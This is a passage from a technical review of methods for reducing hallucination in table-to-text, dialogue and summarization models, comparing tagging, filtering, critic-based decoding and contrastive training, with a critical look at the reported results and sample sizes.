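They therefore labeled each word of the WikiBio targets as supported or unsupported. Nouns, adjectives and numbers first get a score for each row of the table. The score is 1 if the word occurs in the row. Otherwise it depends on c, the number of times the word and the row's contents occur together across the dataset:

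score = ((c − m) / (M − m))²

M is the highest such count for any word with that row, and the score is 0 if c is below m, which they set to 5. "Cyclist" can therefore count as supported by a table that only has "cycling". Each word gets its highest score across all rows. A program then uses grammar to split the sentence into short statements and averages the scores within each one, so all the words in a statement get the same label. When people checked 300 sentences, 80.6% of the words labeled unsupported were in fact unsupported, but about 40% of all unsupported words had not been labeled that way.

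The labels control a decoder with three branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. Each branch is an LSTM, and the model takes a weighted sum of their hidden states before choosing a word. The fluency branch always has a weight of 0.5 during training. The other 0.5 goes to the content branch for supported words and to the hallucination branch for unsupported ones. For example, if the table doesn't support "Italian" in "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", only that word trains the hallucination branch.

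The user chooses each branch's weight when the model generates text. Rebuffel and colleagues settled on 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency. Turning off the hallucination branch raised PARENT precision from 79.0 to 80.4 but lowered recall from 46.4 to 45.0. The extra branches doubled training time from 5 hours to 10.

### Was the WikiBio result a replication?

Rebuffel and colleagues reported these automatic scores on WikiBio, shown here with Filippova's own result for hal_WO:

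| System | BLEU | PARENT precision / recall / F |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged LSTM with copying | 41.77 | 79.75 / 45.02 / 55.28 |
| Three-branch decoder | 41.56 | 79.00 / 46.40 / 56.16 |
| hal_WO in Rebuffel and colleagues | 36.50 | 79.50 / 40.50 / 51.70 |
| hal_WO in Filippova | 36.5 | 79.5 / 40.9 / 51.7 |

They wrote that they ran their own implementation of hal_WO. But three of its four scores match the published ones exactly, and all four end in zero. The row also omits sentence length and the rate of unsupported words, which they could have computed from their own model's output. They may have copied the published figures and made one mistake, so the row is weak evidence that anyone has replicated the WikiBio result.

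It is also weak evidence for their conclusion that a sentence-level tag lowers recall. If the figures are Filippova's, the comparison is between her small model without copying and a much larger model with copying.

Their human evaluation on WikiBio left out hal_WO and the untagged LSTM but included a model trained on targets from which a program had deleted every word labeled unsupported. Raters found 86.1% of this model's sentences factual, compared with 76.6% for the three-branch decoder, but its sentences expressed fewer table cells (4.07 against 4.46). Some of them broke off, such as "polina miller (born november 23, 1988) is a." Filippova had warned that careless cleaning would have this effect.

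### The test on noisier data

Rebuffel and colleagues tested hal_WO themselves on ToTTo, training on the original Wikipedia sentences rather than the versions that annotators had cleaned. The input was the table cells that annotators had highlighted as relevant. All the models had a copy mechanism, so the test also shows how a tag works with one.

| Model | Fully factual | Fully or mostly factual | Fully or mostly fluent | Cells expressed |
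|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged | 20.6% | 53.0% | 55.9% | 2.82 |
| With hal_WO | 32.4% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 2.73 |
| Unsupported words deleted | 50.0% | 70.6% | 29.4% | 2.71 |
| Three-branch decoder | 55.9% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 3.61 |

The tag helped, but much less than the word-level labels did. The sample was probably very small, though. Every percentage is within a tenth of a point of a multiple of 1/34, which would be unlikely unless raters judged about 34 sentences per system. The paper gives no sample size for ToTTo, but says the evaluation followed the same protocol as the one on WikiBio, which used 300 tables.

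If the number was 34, then 7 sentences were fully factual without a tag, 11 with hal_WO and 19 with the three-branch decoder. The tag's gain would be 12 ± 21 points, which could easily be chance. The three-branch decoder's lead over the tag would be 24 ± 23 points, which is borderline.

Rebuffel and colleagues blamed the tag's poor results on a shortage of training examples with a hallucination ratio of 0. This suggests that they gave the model the ratio itself instead of sorting the examples into five groups. If the ratio is measured by word overlap, 0 means that every word of the target occurs in the source, even "is" and "the". Few sentences meet this condition, and those that do may be little more than lists of table entries. That could explain why the tagged model described a voltage regulator with "Output voltage range 1.25 - 37 - 37."

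Splitting ToTTo's training examples into five equal groups would have put about 24,000 in the cleanest group and avoided the shortage. But the lowest tag only means that a target is cleaner than most, and in a very noisy dataset even the cleanest fifth may contain a lot of unsupported text. hal_LM might have handled ordinary function words better, but the researchers did not test it.

In a separate experiment, reported in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) trained a similar LSTM on the cleaned ToTTo sentences, and raters judged 79% of 100 outputs faithful. For the untagged LSTM trained on the original sentences, the figure was 20.6%. The raters were different, and the annotators who cleaned the sentences had also fixed pronouns and grammar, so noise may not account for the whole gap. But the gap is so large that noise probably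 accounts for much of it, and the tag closed only a small part.

### Tagging a pretrained model

The tag worked more clearly in dialogue. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) wanted a system whose replies contain only information from a given Wikipedia passage. Their training data, Wizard of Wikipedia, consists of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, one of whom could consult Wikipedia. The worker with access often added opinions and stories. One, given a passage saying that many consider Tim Duncan the greatest Spurs player of all time, wrote "My boy Timmy D the greatest Spurs player ever to play". Of the 73,571 training replies, 44% used the first person, and a classifier labeled only 23% as following from the passage.

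Rashkin and colleagues put three tags in front of each input:

- whether the reply uses words like "I" and "my"
- whether the share of its words that occur in the passage is high, medium or low, with a third of the replies in each group
- whether a classifier judges that the passage entails the reply, meaning that the reply must be true if the passage is

The second tag is close to the reverse of hal_WO. They noted that Filippova's approach was similar to theirs, but they fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5, two language models already trained on large amounts of text.

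Three raters scored 100 replies from each system from 1 to 5. With the tags set to their most faithful values, T5's average faithfulness score rose from 3.66 to 4.64, and fluency stayed at 5.00. Relevance to the conversation fell slightly but statistically significantly, from 4.84 to 4.66. In one conversation, a user asked when a chemist had made the perfume Chanel No. 5. The untagged model answered "he was making it in the 1920s", while the tagged model repeated the whole passage about why Chanel felt the time was right for such a scent.

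The choice of score made a large difference. On the development data, the classifier judged 44.4% of T5's replies entailed without tags, 60.7% with the word-overlap tag alone, 80.0% with the entailment tag alone, and 89.4% with all three tags. This measure favors the entailment tag because the same kind of classifier assigned that tag and judged the replies. Human ratings of faithfulness correlated more strongly with word overlap (0.83) than with entailment (0.68), which supports using a simple overlap score when the output reuses the words of its source.

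### Filtering works better here

Rashkin and colleagues also trained T5 without tags on only the replies that passed all three tests, about 12,000 replies or a sixth of the data. Another version used both tags and resampling, which means drawing up to ten replies for each input and stopping at the first that passed the tests. The results below are for topics that also occur in the training data.

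| Version of T5 | BLEU | Words found in the passage | Replies judged entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 7.6 | 64.0% | 45.1% |
| Three tags | 8.6 | 84.3% | 89.0% |
| Three tags and resampling | 8.4 | 85.0% | 94.0% |
| Trained on faithful replies only | 8.8 | 85.6% | 91.9% |

Filtering did slightly better than tagging on all three measures, and the tagged model beat it on entailment only with resampling. Raters did not judge the filtered model, so we don't know whether its replies were as relevant as the tagged model's.

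Filippova had found the opposite. Her filtered model did clearly worse than her tagged one, even though it was trained on almost ten times as many examples as the filtered T5. Pretraining most likely explains the difference. T5 could already write fluent English and only had to learn which kind of reply to give, while her LSTM had to learn to write from the filtered pairs alone. Noisy pairs help such a model because they still teach it vocabulary and grammar.

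T5's much larger size could also have contributed, as could the use of three tests, which probably select faithful text better than word overlap alone. Fine-tuning T5 on the cleanest fifth of WikiBio would help separate these explanations. If pretraining is the reason, tagging has lost much of its advantage over filtering, because developers now rarely train text generators from scratch. A tagged model can still write in several styles, as Rashkin and colleagues pointed out, but this doesn't help a user who always wants the most faithful style.

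### Avoiding retraining

Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, objected that both of these tagging methods require training a new language model. This adds little work if a developer has to fine-tune a model anyway, but it means the methods can't be used with a model whose training is already finished.

Their alternative leaves the generator alone and trains a second model, the critic, to judge whether the text so far matches the data. At each step, the critic checks the five most likely next tokens, and the system chooses the one with the highest value of

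ln P(token | earlier tokens, data) + λ × ln P(match | text so far with this token, data)

where λ sets the critic's influence. The critic learns from the beginnings of real training sentences, which count as matches, and from corrupted versions of them. For a ship called the A-Rosa Luna, "The A-Rosa Luna" is a match and "The A-Rosa operated" is not.

On WebNLG, a dataset of short factual descriptions, annotators found major hallucinations in 40 of 100 outputs from the original model and in 29 of 100 with one of the best critics. This difference of 11 ± 13 points could be due to chance, but an automatic entailment score also rose from 0.841 to 0.868, a statistically significant gain.

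The critic slows down generation, and Lango and Dušek acknowledged that it may work less well if the training data is too noisy. This is a serious problem for data like WikiBio, because the critic's training treats every real target as a match for its table. The pair about Emadi, for example, would train the critic to accept "british" as fitting his table.

Other researchers compare predictions with and without the source during generation, much as hal_LM does when scoring training data. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, change the score of each possible next token when the summarizer is uncertain:

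score = log P(token | earlier tokens, source) − λ × log P(token | earlier tokens)

This penalizes words that are likely regardless of the source. If λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the source, which measures how much the source raises the token's probability. The score is negative exactly when the model without the source gives the token a higher probability than the model with it, which is one of hal_LM's two conditions for counting a token as unsupported. But van der Poel and colleagues took the idea from a 2016 paper on conversation models, not from Filippova.

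Their results on BBC news summaries were modest. For the stronger of their two summarizers, one automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. They did no human evaluation.

Xiao and Wang tried penalizing uncertainty. They trained five models and lowered a continuation's score when the models' predictions for it differed. On ToTTo, a mild penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84% but lowered the share of fluent ones from 92% to 83%. When they doubled the penalty, 80% of sentences were faithful and 73% were fluent.

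These methods may do even less for larger models. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) applied several of them to Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, after fine-tuning it on the cleaned ToTTo data. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an entailment score of 46.4, compared with 46.2 for the critic and 46.4 for the mutual-information method. Context-aware decoding, a related method that also subtracts predictions made without the source, scored 46.3. Context-aware decoding did help with summaries of medical articles, where it raised a different faithfulness score from 46.9 to 52.7.

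### Training on deliberately unfaithful text

Two groups have since improved faithfulness by giving large language models examples of what not to write. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, used one tag for faithful answers and another for unfaithful ones. They credited the tags to earlier work on controllable generation and did not mention Filippova.

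Instead of looking for noise in existing data, they produced it. Their method, RHIO, disables 100 of the model's retrieval heads, the parts of its attention mechanism that copy information from the input. The model then makes mistakes similar to those it makes normally. The researchers trained Llama 2 on good answers with the faithful tag and on these damaged answers with the unfaithful one. When generating, the system runs the model with each tag and combines the two sets of scores for the next token:

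(1 + α) × score with the faithful tag − α × score with the unfaithful tag

They set α to 0.2. The unfaithful tag thus helps to make the output more faithful.

On questions from five datasets, an automatic checker found that the documents supported 73.0% of the smaller model's statements after ordinary fine-tuning. The tags raised this to 80.0%, and combining the scores raised it to 82.4%, about the same as GPT-4o (82.3%). The gains depended on the kind of noise, and were only marginal when answers were damaged by swapping names or relations.

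The evidence on completeness is mixed. On one dataset, the smaller model included 42.1% of the claims in the reference answers, down from 47.9%. But human raters gave the larger RHIO model 3.8 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 3.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. They also judged more of its answers fully faithful (87.5% against 76.8%).

Duong and colleagues also generated unfaithful text, but their method, SCOPE, does not use tags. They first fine-tuned a language model on half of the data. For each example in the other half, they generated a flawed version of the target by switching at random between the fine-tuned model, which received the source, and the original model, which did not. The original model supplied roughly half of the tokens, so the result was fluent but only partly related to the source.

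They then trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the real target y to the flawed version y⁻, by minimizing

−log σ(β × [log (P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)) − log (P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x))])

P₀ is the model before this stage, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the real target gains probability relative to the flawed one. The model learns almost nothing if the noise makes the flawed text too different from the target, but if the two are too similar, it lowers the probability of both and starts to repeat itself.

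On ToTTo, SCOPE raised the entailment score of the smaller Llama 2 model from 46.4 to 51.9. For 125 tables, human judges compared SCOPE's sentences with those from ordinary fine-tuning. They judged SCOPE more faithful for 50 tables, less faithful for 19, and tied for the rest.

SCOPE assumes that the real target is the better text, which is often wrong in noisy data. It still improved faithfulness on BBC summaries, whose references contain many unsupported details, raising an automatic score from 56.3 to 65.1. Overlap with the references fell from 34.9 to 27.6 on a standard measure. Duong and colleagues suggested that the model was avoiding irrelevant content, but the drop could also mean that it was leaving out useful information. They did not compare SCOPE with hallucination tags or test it on WikiBio.
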